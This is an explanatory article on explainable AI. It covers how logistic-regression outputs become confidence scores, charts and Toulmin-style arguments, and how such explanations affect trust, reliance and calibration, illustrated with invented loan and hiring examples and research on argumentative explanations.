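# Explaining AI recommendations with reasons that depend on the model's confidence, and what this does to user trust

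## What is a reason-giving explanation, and what is a model's confidence?

Lenders, hospitals and many other organisations use machine-learning models to advise people on decisions. The model recommends a decision from the facts of a case, such as a loan application, and a loan officer or doctor then accepts or rejects the recommendation. A reason-giving explanation adds statements for or against the recommendation for the person to weigh, such as "approve, because the applicant's debt is low". Some designs also fit the wording of the reasons to the model's confidence, so that the explanation for a clear-cut case reads differently from the explanation for an uncertain one. This work is part of explainable AI, the field that studies how to make models' outputs understandable to people, and it draws on the theory of argument and the psychology of trust in machines.

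### How a model turns features into a probability

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "will repay" and "will not repay". Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, starts from a fixed number, the intercept, and adds a contribution for each feature, a feature being one input such as the applicant's debt. A positive contribution pushes the output towards "will repay" and a negative one pushes it away:

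s = intercept + the sum of the contributions

The sum s can take any value, so the logistic function then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives 50%, and large positive sums approach 100% without reaching it.

Take an invented loan model with four features, and two invented applicants:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | +0.2 | +0.2 |
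| Job | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Debt | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Credit history | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| No missed payments | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sum s | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of repayment | 96% | 55% |

Each contribution comes from a weight the model learned from past loans. Suppose the weight for debt is −0.5 for every $10,000, and the average applicant owes $30,000. Applicant A owes $10,000, two units below the average, so the contribution is −0.5 × −2 = +1.0. Applicant B owes $52,000, and the same arithmetic gives −1.1.

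How much each of these numbers changes the probability depends on the sum, so they can't be read as percentage points. If A's debt rose to the average, the sum would fall from 3.2 to 2.2 and the probability from 96% to 90%. Lowering B's debt to the average would raise the probability from 55% to 79%, although the two debt contributions are nearly the same size. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a feature changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%.

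In this example, the model recommends approval whenever repayment is more likely than not. (A real lender would require a much higher probability of repayment, since few loans are worth a 45% chance of default.) A and B then get the same recommendation, "approve", with very different confidence scores. A confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its output being correct. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) defines it as the predicted probability of the most likely outcome, so an applicant with a 30% chance of repaying would get "decline" with a confidence of 70%.

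### One output in three forms

The shortest way to show A's result to the officer is a score: "Approve. Confidence: 96%." In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead told participants how many times out of ten the model is correct on similar people, because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. One drawback is that rounding at the top of the scale would turn A's 96% into ten times out of ten.

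A bar chart of the contributions gives the officer more to look at:

```
Job                  +1.2  ████████████
Debt                 +1.0  ██████████
Credit history       +0.5  █████
No missed payments   +0.3  ███
```

With logistic regression the bars come straight from the weights. When a model is too complicated for that, researchers estimate the bars. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), varies the case many times, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the closest variants counting most. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), takes the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output, and divides it among the features. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is its weight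 times its distance from the average, as with A's debt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that SHAP guarantees a single correct division only once the researcher has chosen how to compute the model's output when some features are missing, and that this choice affects the bars.

The third form is a short argument:

> Approve. Applicant A will almost certainly repay, mainly because A has a steady job and little debt. Applicants with steady jobs and little debt usually repay.

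For B, the chart would have two bars pointing each way. According to Zhang and colleagues, designers hoped that such charts would make people cautious because, when certainty is low, perhaps no feature stands out and the explanation looks ambivalent. In B's case, two of the bars are long, but certainty is low because the four contributions cancel exactly, leaving only the intercept. An applicant who was average in every respect would have no bars and the same 55%, so the score alone cannot distinguish strong reasons on both sides from no reasons on either.

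### Where confidence belongs in an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin developed a method for breaking arguments into parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his standard example, which Verheij (2009) discusses in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker claims that a man named Harry is a British subject. If a listener asks what the claim is based on, the speaker offers data, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. If the listener then asks how that fact leads to the claim, the speaker needs a warrant. This is a general rule, such as that someone born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.

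Since the rule holds only generally, the speaker should qualify the claim with "presumably" rather than assert it outright. A rebuttal states circumstances in which the rule would fail, for example if Harry's parents were aliens or if he has become an American. Toulmin calls the support for the warrant its backing, which in Harry's case is the law on nationality.

Applicant A's argument has the same parts. The claim is that A will repay, and the data are A's job and debt. The warrant is that applicants with steady jobs and little debt usually repay, and the lender's records of past loans are its backing. A rebuttal might be that A has debts that are not on the application. None of these parts needs to change with the model's confidence. A owes $10,000 whether the model's score is 96% or 60%, and the warrant is about applicants in general. Confidence belongs in the qualifier, which is "almost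 certainly" for A and would have to be something like "slightly more likely than not" for B.

At least one working system varies its wording with the model's confidence. *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (Berman, 2024) describes a browser game in which a chatbot helps players guess whether people are introverted or extraverted from their taste in music. The chatbot opens with "I think this person is introverted" or with a weaker form that begins "If I had to guess", depending on how confident its logistic regression model is.

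Toulmin's qualifier, as Verheij explains it, grades the step from the data to the claim, but the 96% comes from all four features together. Low debt on its own, with everything else average, would give a sum of 1.2 and a probability of 77%. So "A will almost certainly repay, because A's debt is low" overstates what the debt can support, even though the model did output the 96% behind "almost certainly". To be accurate, an explanation has to grade the claim and the individual reasons separately. Berman measures the force of a single reason by the size of its contribution, which would make A's job a strong reason and the absence of missed payments a weak one. The contribution does not measure feature confidence, which is how sure the system is about one feature. For example, it does not show whether anyone has verified B's $52,000 of debt.

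### Calibrated scores

The phrase "almost certainly" is only as reliable as the confidence score it is based on. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right when it gives that score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Formally, the probability that a prediction is correct, given a confidence of p, should equal p for every p.

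Suppose the lender looks back at 100 approved applicants who scored 96%, like A, and 100 who scored 55%, like B, and finds that 86 of the first group and 53 of the second repaid. The model was overconfident by 10 points in the first group and by 2 in the second. Researchers often average such gaps, weighting each group by its size, and call the result the expected calibration error, which is 6 points here. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every sum s by a single number, which the developers fit on cases that the model did not train on. Dividing by 1.75 turns A's 96% into 86% and B's 55% into 53%. Both recommendations stay the same, but "almost certainly" is now hard to justify for A.

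Calibration is a property of groups, so it cannot show whether A in particular will default. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. A model that gave all 200 applicants the same score of 69.5% would be perfectly calibrated, since 139 of them repaid, but its scores could not distinguish A from B.

The logistic formula does not guarantee calibration. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. On one set of images, the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while that of an old five-layer network was close to its accuracy. Those networks are now dated, but miscalibration is still a problem. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that scores can obey the rules of probability without being calibrated, and that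 a model can lose its calibration after deployment if conditions change. A loan model trained on years of low unemployment could lose its calibration in a recession, and its explanations would still be worded as confidently as before.

### Trust, reliance and the question for the evidence

An officer who reads these explanations may come to trust the system, rely on it, or both. Trust is an attitude, what a person says or believes about the system's reliability, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the officer follows the recommendation or rejects it.

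Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, suggest that studies may disagree about the effect of explanations partly because they confuse trust with reliance. They compare two experiments from 2019 that were both presented as measuring trust. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, counted how often they followed the model, and found that explanations made them follow it more often. Cheng and colleagues showed people different interfaces to an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations did not change it. The two results need not conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

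Researchers also cannot safely infer trust from reliance, or reliance from trust. Scharowski and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. An officer with a long queue may follow a system she distrusts. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, reports several in which people's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

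Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition of overreliance, counting only cases where a person starts with the correct answer and gives it up for the system's wrong one. Calibrated reliance means following recommendations when they are correct and rejecting them when they are wrong. Persuasion is an increase in how often people follow recommendations, regardless of whether the recommendations are correct.

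An explanation that only persuades people to follow the model can look successful. Zhang and colleagues looked again at Lai and Tan's results and noticed that the model was right 87% of the time, while people on their own were right 51% of the time. With a gap that large, anything that makes people follow the model more will improve their decisions on average. The explanations had led people to accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong.

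We therefore need to know whether explanations that give reasons, and word them according to confidence, calibrate people's reliance or persuade them. In the loan example, an explanation that calibrates would lead the officer to approve A quickly and look harder at B, perhaps by asking for proof of the debt. A persuasive one would make her more willing to approve both, including the applicants in B's group who will default. Other attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Berman wrote in 2024 that he knew of no data showing that Toulmin-style arguments help people and AI systems work together.

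## Why give reasons instead of a score or a chart?

Philosophers have argued for reason-giving explanations without relying on such data. One argument starts from moral responsibility, and another from how people come to trust experts.

### The argument from responsibility

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a human resources manager called Herbert, whose company uses a system that ranks job applicants. The system gives a Black woman called April a low rank because of her race and gender. If the company lets the system decide by itself, there may be nobody who is to blame for the discrimination. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The argument for closing it with reasons goes roughly like this:

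1. When an AI-supported decision seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person who is rightly to blame for it.
2. Often the only suitable person is one who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision.
3. That person is responsible for the decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, including that it is wrong.
4. If she cannot find out why the system made its recommendation, she is often not in that position.
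5. Reasons are the kind of explanation best suited to putting her in that position.

Baum and colleagues want there to be someone to blame, partly because the risk of blame makes people careful and partly because April deserves someone to hold to account. April's treatment came from a system that people built and chose to use, whereas the victim of a natural disaster has nobody to blame.

It is hard to single out a developer, or a manager who bought the system, as responsible instead of Herbert, because so many people contribute to such a system and perhaps none of them could have foreseen how it would rank April. It might even be the least biased system that anyone could have built. Herbert, however, sees the recommendation and can reject it. This could make him a convenient scapegoat for a bad product, but Baum and colleagues do not excuse companies that could and should have done more.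 They also accept that a system may make some decisions without a human, when there is no time to hand over, as in a self-driving car, or when little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

When Herbert sees only the recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April, but if a trustworthy body has accredited the system, he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. He is then responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination, just as someone who switches on a light and electrocutes a neighbour, through circumstances nobody could have foreseen, is responsible only for switching on the light. An explanation could help Herbert discover the discrimination. If it names April's university, hobbies and postcode as the main factors, he may realise that the university is a historically Black one and that she lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the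 system ranked similar applicants.

Explanations matter most when Herbert and the system disagree. In another version of the case, Herbert has put April in his top three and the system has not. She has excellent grades, relevant experience and a foreign language, which are good but not conclusive reasons to include her. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern he missed, for example that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because a recommendation that only ever confirms what Herbert already thinks is useless to him.

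A defender of plain scores could argue that Herbert should follow whoever has the better track record, and that a calibrated confidence score summarises the system's record on similar cases. Baum and colleagues concede that comparing track records sometimes works, but they reply that the two records may be equally good and that in hiring it is hard to establish who was right. Their reply is weaker for loans, since the lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid.

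A score also doesn't show which facts the model relied on. Suppose the loan officer hears that applicant B has just lost the job listed on the application. She can't tell from "Approve. Confidence: 55%" whether the model has already taken this into account, but she can see from "approve, because B has a steady job" that it hasn't.

The argument is weaker against charts. According to Baum and colleagues, an explanation should let the decision-maker tell whether she and the system disagree about the facts or about how much each fact counts for or against the decision. For a logistic regression model, a bar chart already gives her much of this information. The officer can see on B's chart that the job contributed +1.2 and the debt −1.1, and can object to either. The chart doesn't show how certain the system is of each fact, which Baum and colleagues list as another possible source of disagreement.

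Bars are also a poor way to show how one fact changes the force of another. In the most complicated version of the case, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system discounts the Yale degree because of the bribe, and also counts the bribe as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. A single negative bar for the bribe would not let him separate the point he accepts from the one he rejects. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different recommendation, would not help him do this either. An example is "without the bribe, the system would have recommended April". The loan model doesn't have this problem because it only adds up its contributions, so an officer who can read the chart would lose little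 without sentences.

Even if all five premises are true, they do not show that reasons improve decisions. Suppose a loan officer reads accurate reasons, finds them convincing and approves a loan that later defaults. She could still have known what she was doing and is responsible for the decision, but she also relied too much on the model.

### What it means for a model to have reasons

Baum and colleagues apply to AI systems a distinction that philosophers make for people, even though a model such as logistic regression has no beliefs. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is whatever the person acted on, true or not. If someone eats spinach because they think it is a good source of iron, that is a motivating reason but not a normative one, since spinach is not a good source of iron. Explanations should give the system's motivating reasons,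 because systems make mistakes and the decision-maker needs to be able to find those mistakes.

Under a functional definition, a piece of information is a system's motivating reason if it plays the right role in determining the output, so the system doesn't have to be aware of anything. B's debt is a reason against approval because the figure of $52,000 lowered the sum, and it would be one even if the figure were a typing error. An explanation can leave out minor reasons, as people do when they explain themselves, but it must not include confabulated reasons, which had no part in producing the output.

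Giving reasons is harder when the recommendation comes from a neural network. The network may not reason in the relevant sense, or its reasoning may be spread over too many artificial neurons for anyone to read, or may not translate into human concepts. Baum and colleagues reply that people's explanations of their own actions are also approximations of something far more complex. They suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar cases, much as LIME does, and taking the reasons from that model.

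However, two models can make the same recommendations for different reasons. If nearly all the applicants from one university live in the same district, a simple model that uses the university will match a complex one that uses the postcode. Herbert would then get a reason that predicts the system's recommendations for most applicants but isn't the one the system used. To find out which factor the system uses, researchers would have to vary the university and the postcode separately.

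### The argument from trust

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for those who deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). After an amendment in July 2026, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Act leaves open how much transparency is enough for people who are not experts in machine learning. They propose that systems offer reasons, counterfactuals and confidence, which they call the RCC approach.

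The argument for giving reasons starts by describing a decision support system as an "epistemic quasi-partner". The partnership is "epistemic" because the system contributes knowledge that the person lacks, as an expert colleague would. It is "quasi" because it is a useful fiction, since a system cannot bear social responsibility for what it contributes. The argument also assumes that people regard a partner, real or fictional, as a trustworthy source if it explains its conclusions by sound practices, such as giving reasons, responding to counterexamples and stating how confident it is. If so, people will trust systems that explain their conclusions in the same way. This trust is also only epistemic, meaning that people trust the system to find statistical regularities, not to act morally.

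Dorsch and Moll argue for giving reasons with a thought experiment about two hikers who disagree at a fork in the path. One hiker knows the mountains, and her partner knows only the navigation technology. Before changing her mind, she would want to hear his reasons, how his answer would change in different circumstances, and how confident he is. This is a plausible account of what would persuade her, but a partner with an outdated map could answer all her questions and still send her the wrong way, unless she knows the terrain well enough to notice.

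They also give a template for the finished explanation. Filled in for applicant B, it would read:

> Approve (55% confident), because B has a steady job. If B's job were only average, confidence in approval would fall to 27%, and the recommendation would be to decline (73% confident).

If applicant A's job were only average, the model would still recommend approval, with 88% confidence. Both applicants have the same reason in their favour, but the officer can see from the counterfactual that only B's approval depends on it.

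Dorsch and Moll base their case against charts partly on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores helped people adjust their reliance and bar charts did not. They conclude that charts are "epistemically opaque", meaning that readers have to work out the reasons for themselves. But the scores and charts in that experiment contained different information, so it cannot show that sentences are better than pictures. Dorsch and Moll accept that the problem is not pictures in general, since graphical counterfactuals did slightly better than written ones in an experiment by Le and colleagues. They also report that Hase and Bansal found bar charts better than if-then rules at helping students predict a model's output, which they attribute to the students' training in computer science or statistics and to the different measure. If the training explains the result, loan officers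 who read such charts every day might do well with them too.

### Mental models and human likeness

Dorsch and Moll reject two other theories of what makes an explanation good. According to the first, people need a mental model of the system, an internal picture of how it works, and a good explanation helps them build one by describing how the system generates its outputs. Dorsch and Moll object that people routinely trust machines whose workings they don't understand, and that such explanations suit developers better than users. They add that the theory cannot account for the effect of confidence scores, which give no information about how the system works.

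In a variant of this theory, the person needs to know when the system makes mistakes. Dorsch and Moll reply that drivers trust their cars without knowing what would stop the engine from starting, and that a confidence score does not reveal the causes of errors. This reply seems insufficient. If the scores are calibrated, the officer can infer that about 45 in 100 recommendations like B's are wrong, which is much of what she needs to know. The car example is about what makes people trust a machine, but the officer also needs to know when not to trust it.

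The other account is based on anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat machines as if they were human. People trust human behaviour that has a reasonable explanation, so on this view a system should explain itself as a person would. Dorsch and Moll think this account fits the experiments but is bad ethical advice. Human-like explanations may work by exploiting people's bias towards those who look and talk like them, and they encourage people to credit machines with qualities that machines do not have.

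Dorsch and Moll's own theory is meant to avoid this with the word "quasi", but users see only the explanation, not that word. The example explanations include "I made this decision because..." and "I am 90% confident". Designers could drop the "I", as in the loan explanations above, and keep the reasons, which are useful whether or not they sound human. Dorsch and Moll leave open whether it is ethical to increase people's trust in machines at all.

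### False reasons and missing scores

To compare these theories, Dorsch and Moll judge a reason by its effect on perceived trustworthiness, a term that covers both trust and reliance. This is their shorthand for the longer principle that a good explanation calibrates people's reliance. The shorthand leaves out whether the recommendations are right.

A false reason can easily pass the shorter test. "Approve, because B's savings would cover the debt" makes the loan look safer even if the model has no data on savings. Dorsch and Moll assume that the system cannot lie or intentionally mislead, but false reasons can also occur without any intent to mislead. For example, a developer might have added a program that writes plausible reasons without any input from the model.

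The longer principle, on which a reason that made people accept bad loans would count as a bad reason, only partly solves this problem. A system could attach an invented, convincing reason to every recommendation with a calibrated confidence above 90%, and a vague reason to all the others. People might rely on it very sensibly, but Herbert would still have no way to find out why it gave April a low rank.

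In *John Dorsch*, a write-up of a talk Dorsch gave to their discussion group in Prague, Peleška and Krutský (2025) call for a fidelity condition, under which an explanation should reflect the model's actual reasoning. The argument from responsibility already includes such a condition, since it rules out made-up reasons. It needs the condition because a decision-maker with a made-up reason is not in a position to know what she is doing. The argument from trust does not include the condition, so it would have to be added. The condition also needs a threshold, because every short explanation simplifies. Peleška and Krutský want to rule out "overly simplified" explanations but do not specify how much simplification is too much.

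Dorsch and Moll acknowledge that their approach applies only when the system's output is explainable in human terms and reliable confidence scores are available. The loan model meets the first condition because its features have everyday names, unlike the pixels used by a model that analyzes photographs.

On the second condition, Peleška and Krutský object that giving a confidence value for each prediction is often not feasible, because most performance measures, such as accuracy, describe the model as a whole. Dorsch and Moll invite this objection by listing accuracy among the figures that could serve as confidence. Overall accuracy would be the same for A and B, and it would not fall if B's job changed, so their template needs a score for each case. Logistic regression and many other classifiers output such a score, so the objection is too strong as a general claim. Making sure that the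 score is calibrated is harder than obtaining it.

Neither argument can establish that people decide better when they get reasons, and researchers in at least one branch of explainable AI have seldom checked. In *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, Moll and Dorsch (2025) applied RCC to work published between 2017 and 2025 on systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Some of the methods they reviewed explain the reasoning explicitly, while others give users visual or textual cues from which to infer it. Studies of these methods rarely measured whether people's decisions improved.

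*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that researchers who test explanations on people commonly ask them for ratings, such as how comprehensible an explanation is, and argues that they should also measure whether the explanations change what people do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers, and some of those studies recorded whether people believed the explanations were useful without checking whether they were.

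## How is a model's output turned into arguments for and against?

Made-up reasons don't help find a model's mistakes, so it matters where the reasons come from. With a simple model such as logistic regression, a program can get the reasons directly from the weights. With more complicated models, researchers have to estimate them. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text.

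### Reading arguments off the weights

Berman's 2024 workshop paper on the music game also gives a procedure for linear models. As with debt in the loan model, a feature raises the output if its weight and its difference from the average have the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ. The program words the fact according to whether the value is above or below average, for example "the person likes danceable music". It bases the general rule (Toulmin's warrant) on the sign of the weight, for example that people who like danceable music tend to be extraverted. In the game, the chatbot gives its strongest fact when the player asks why, and adds the rule only if the player still doesn't understand.

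Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a doctoral thesis, extends the procedure to a family of models that includes logistic regression. The designer can now compare the case with any reference case, not only with the average:

contribution = weight × (value − reference value)

With the average applicant as the reference, the arguments about applicant B are as follows:

| | Fact about B | Rule the model has learned | Contribution |
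|---|---|---|---|
| For | B has a relatively steady job | The model associates steadier jobs with a higher probability of repayment | +1.2 |
| For | B has no missed payments | The model associates a clean payment record with a higher probability | +0.3 |
| Against | B has relatively high debt | The model associates higher debt with a lower probability | −1.1 |
| Against | B has a relatively weak credit history | The model associates a weaker credit history with a lower probability | −0.4 |

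The reasons for and against cancel out, so none of the four explains the approval. The model recommends approval because an average applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, and "approve, because B has a steady job" leaves this out. A more accurate explanation would be: "Approve, but only narrowly, because B is about as likely to repay as the average applicant. B's steady job and clean payment record make up for high debt and a weak credit history."

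The same fact can count for or against an outcome, depending on the reference it is compared with. In one of Berman's examples, a patient considering spinal surgery rates their back pain as 4 out of 10. Compared with an average patient's rating of about 6, the pain is "relatively mild" and counts in favour of a good outcome. If the reference is instead an ideal candidate for surgery with a rating of 1, the pain is "relatively severe" and counts against a good outcome. The predicted probability is the same either way. Similarly, if the lender compared B with someone who owed $60,000, B's debt of $52,000 would contribute +0.4 and become a reason to approve. An explanation that describes a debt as high or low should therefore include the reference used for comparison.

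The procedure works because logistic regression, at least without combined features, has two properties. Each feature contributes independently, so a given debt changes the sum by the same amount whatever the applicant's job. Each effect is also monotonic, so more debt always lowers the probability of repayment. One rule per feature therefore covers every applicant. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, would need a separate rule for each path through the tree. With a neural network, LIME might identify a person's danceability score of 0.34 as important, but it would not show whether the network had learned something about low scores in general or only about scores near 0.34.

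A rule can also include the size of the effect. The explanations in Berman's thesis give a maximum, such as "up to 13 percentage points" for back pain. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so with a weight of −0.5, an extra $10,000 of debt can lower the probability of repayment by at most 12.5 points. The actual drop would be 12.4 points for B but only 2.4 for A, so "up to 12.5 points" would be true for A but would greatly exaggerate how much debt matters.

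### What people infer from an unfinished argument

People rarely state the general rule when they give a reason. Someone who says "it's cold in here, so let's close the window" can rely on the listener to fill in the rule. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, and most short explanations of AI recommendations are enthymemes.

People may fill in the wrong premise. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of each applicant's income and grants the loan if the total is even. Sam earns €31,000, the digits add up to 4, and the bank grants the loan "on the basis of your income". The explanation is true, but Sam will probably conclude that the income was high enough, even though the bank would refuse someone who earned €32,000.

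Berman proves that his explanations avoid this problem. Suppose the officer reads that A will probably repay because A's debt is relatively low. She can infer that A owes less than the reference applicant, since the program uses "relatively low" only in that case. She can also infer that the model treats lower debt as a good sign. The program offers debt as a reason for repayment only if

weight × (A's debt − reference debt) > 0

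A owes less than the reference applicant, so the difference in brackets is negative. The weight must then be negative too, which means the probability falls as debt rises, as the officer inferred. Conversely, if she reads only that the model associates lower debt with repayment, she can infer that A's debt is relatively low.

The proof assumes that people expect a feature's effect to run in one direction, at least over the usual range of values. It also requires a model in which the effect does run in one direction. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, mild back pain might raise the predicted chance of success for most patients and lower it for some. "Relatively mild back pain" could then be an important feature in a prediction and still mislead the reader about the model. Even in logistic regression, some features don't fit the scheme. A patient who reads that treatment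 at a university hospital lowers the chance of success cannot tell whether a public or a private clinic would be better.

The proof is also about the model, which can differ from the world. If total debt and credit-card debt rise and fall together, the model may give card debt a positive weight, although people with more card debt default more often. The statement "people with higher card debt are more likely to repay" would then be false, even though the model does associate higher card debt with repayment. Berman therefore prefers the wording "the model associates" in his thesis, whereas the rules in his 2024 game began "Statistically, people that like...".

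Berman tried the method on a tool that Swedish spine clinics use to predict the results of surgery. The prototype lists up to three factors on each side by default, such as "relatively short duration of leg pain" and "has other illnesses". Four orthopaedic surgeons, including a collaborator on the research, tested it. One surgeon wrote down what he would tell a patient, and his explanation matched the model's reasoning. A surgeon also commented that the effect of age on satisfaction might be a curve. Berman then fitted a curve to the data and found a slight peak at around 35, so the explanations had helped a surgeon notice a simplification in the model.

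Accurate reasons can still come from a weak model. Given one satisfied and one dissatisfied patient picked at random, these models score the satisfied patient higher only 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The workshop did not test whether the surgeons' decisions improved.

### Features that overlap

Listing the contributions one by one can mislead when one feature contains another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, discuss a logistic regression model that classifies texts by the word patterns in them. In their example, the model has to decide whether "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" is a positive review. It finds four patterns:

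| Pattern | Words in the review | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A positive word | "better" | +1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | "hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| "nothing" | "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "nothing" followed by a positive word | "nothing better" | −0.9 |

With an intercept of −0.1, the sum is 0.3 and the probability of a positive review is 57%. The two patterns with "nothing" contribute a total of −1.3, which more than cancels the contribution from "better", and "hot sausages" makes the sum positive. A plain list would still give "better" as the main reason.

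Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's method, AXPLR, shows these relations as a graph. Each pattern becomes an argument for one of the two classes, with the size of the pattern's weight as the argument's base score. AXPLR links overlapping patterns by "support" if they favour the same class and by "attack" if they favour different ones. An argument's strength is its base score plus the strength of its supporters minus the strength of its attackers.

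In one version of the graph, general patterns support or attack more specific ones. "Nothing better" starts with a base score of 0.9 for "negative", gains 0.4 from "nothing", loses 1.2 to "better" and ends at 0.1. The intercept is a default argument for "negative" with a base score of 0.1. It gains 0.1 from "nothing better", loses 0.5 to "hot sausages" and ends at −0.3. The minus sign reverses the conclusion to "positive", and 0.3 is the sum the model computed. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that the graph always gives the same output as the model. In this case it also shows a mistake, because "nothing better" counts towards "negative" when a human reader would take it as high praise.

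In the other version, specific patterns support or attack more general ones. An argument with several targets divides its strength equally among them, so "nothing better" adds 0.45 to "nothing" and subtracts 0.45 from "better". This leaves "better" with 0.75 and "hot sausages" with 0.5, so "better" is again the main reason. Both versions reproduce the model's output exactly, so matching the output is not enough to show which reason was the main one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni acknowledge that the strengths of individual arguments do not exist in the model and call their method "intentionally approximate".

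No feature of the loan model contains another, so AXPLR would give the same contributions as a bar chart. However, the loan explanation could use another of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's ideas. They counted how many supporting arguments it took to outweigh all the opposing ones, and found that three or four were enough for 80% of a set of hotel reviews. For B, the steady job alone isn't enough, because the intercept and the job add up to 1.4 and the points against B add up to 1.5. An explanation that gives sufficient reasons for approving B must therefore also mention the clean payment record.

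In one of two experiments with online workers, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested whether AXPLR's strengths match human judgement. The workers rated how positive or negative the phrases in 500 clothing reviews were. The plain contributions correlated with these ratings at 0.53, and the strengths of AXPLR's main arguments at 0.63 or 0.69, depending on the version. For phrases from text messages that might be spam, the correlations were close to zero, and the workers rarely agreed with each other. The experiment covered only texts for which the model's confidence was above 90%. It measured whether the reasons were plausible to people, not whether the model used them.

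The other experiment tested whether explanations help people to spot fake hotel reviews. Each of 100 workers judged ten reviews and then studied ten others along with the correct answers, a model's predictions and one type of explanation. The workers then judged the original ten again, first without help and then with explanations but no predictions. The average scores out of ten were:

| Type of explanation | Before studying | After studying | With explanations | Model alone |
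|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words (from another model) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Plain list of contributions | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| AXPLR, main arguments only | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| AXPLR, expandable | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

Studying the examples made no significant difference, but having the explanations on screen did. AXPLR was not significantly better than the other types of explanation. The explanations used colours to mark evidence for each answer, so workers could guess the prediction without thinking about the reasons. One worker with eight correct answers called a review fake if it had "more red than green". No group saw predictions without reasons, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the reasons helped.

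### Weight of evidence

There is another way to measure how strongly a fact counts for or against a hypothesis. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) proposes comparing how probable the fact x is if the hypothesis h is true with how probable it is if h is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose that 10% of the borrowers who repaid had owed more than $50,000, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. The weight of evidence that such a debt provides for repayment is then log(0.10 / 0.30), or about −1.1 with natural logarithms. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis, which here is that the borrower will repay.

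To find the new probability, the lender adds this weight to the logarithm of the odds of repayment before the debt was known. If 55% of all applicants repay, the odds are 55 to 45 and their logarithm is 0.2. Adding the weight of −1.1 gives −0.9, which the logistic function converts into 29%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 200 applicants, 110 repay and 90 default. Debts of more than $50,000 are owed by 11 of those who repay and 27 of those who default. So 11 of the 38 applicants with large debts repay, or 29%.

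An explanation in this form separates the starting odds from the evidence about the applicant, which would have shown why the model recommended approving B. But the weights of several facts can be added only if the facts are independent among borrowers who repay and among those who default. If total debt and card debt mostly carry the same information, adding both weights counts that information twice. Logistic regression avoids double counting by fitting all the weights together, but this can also give card debt a misleading positive weight.

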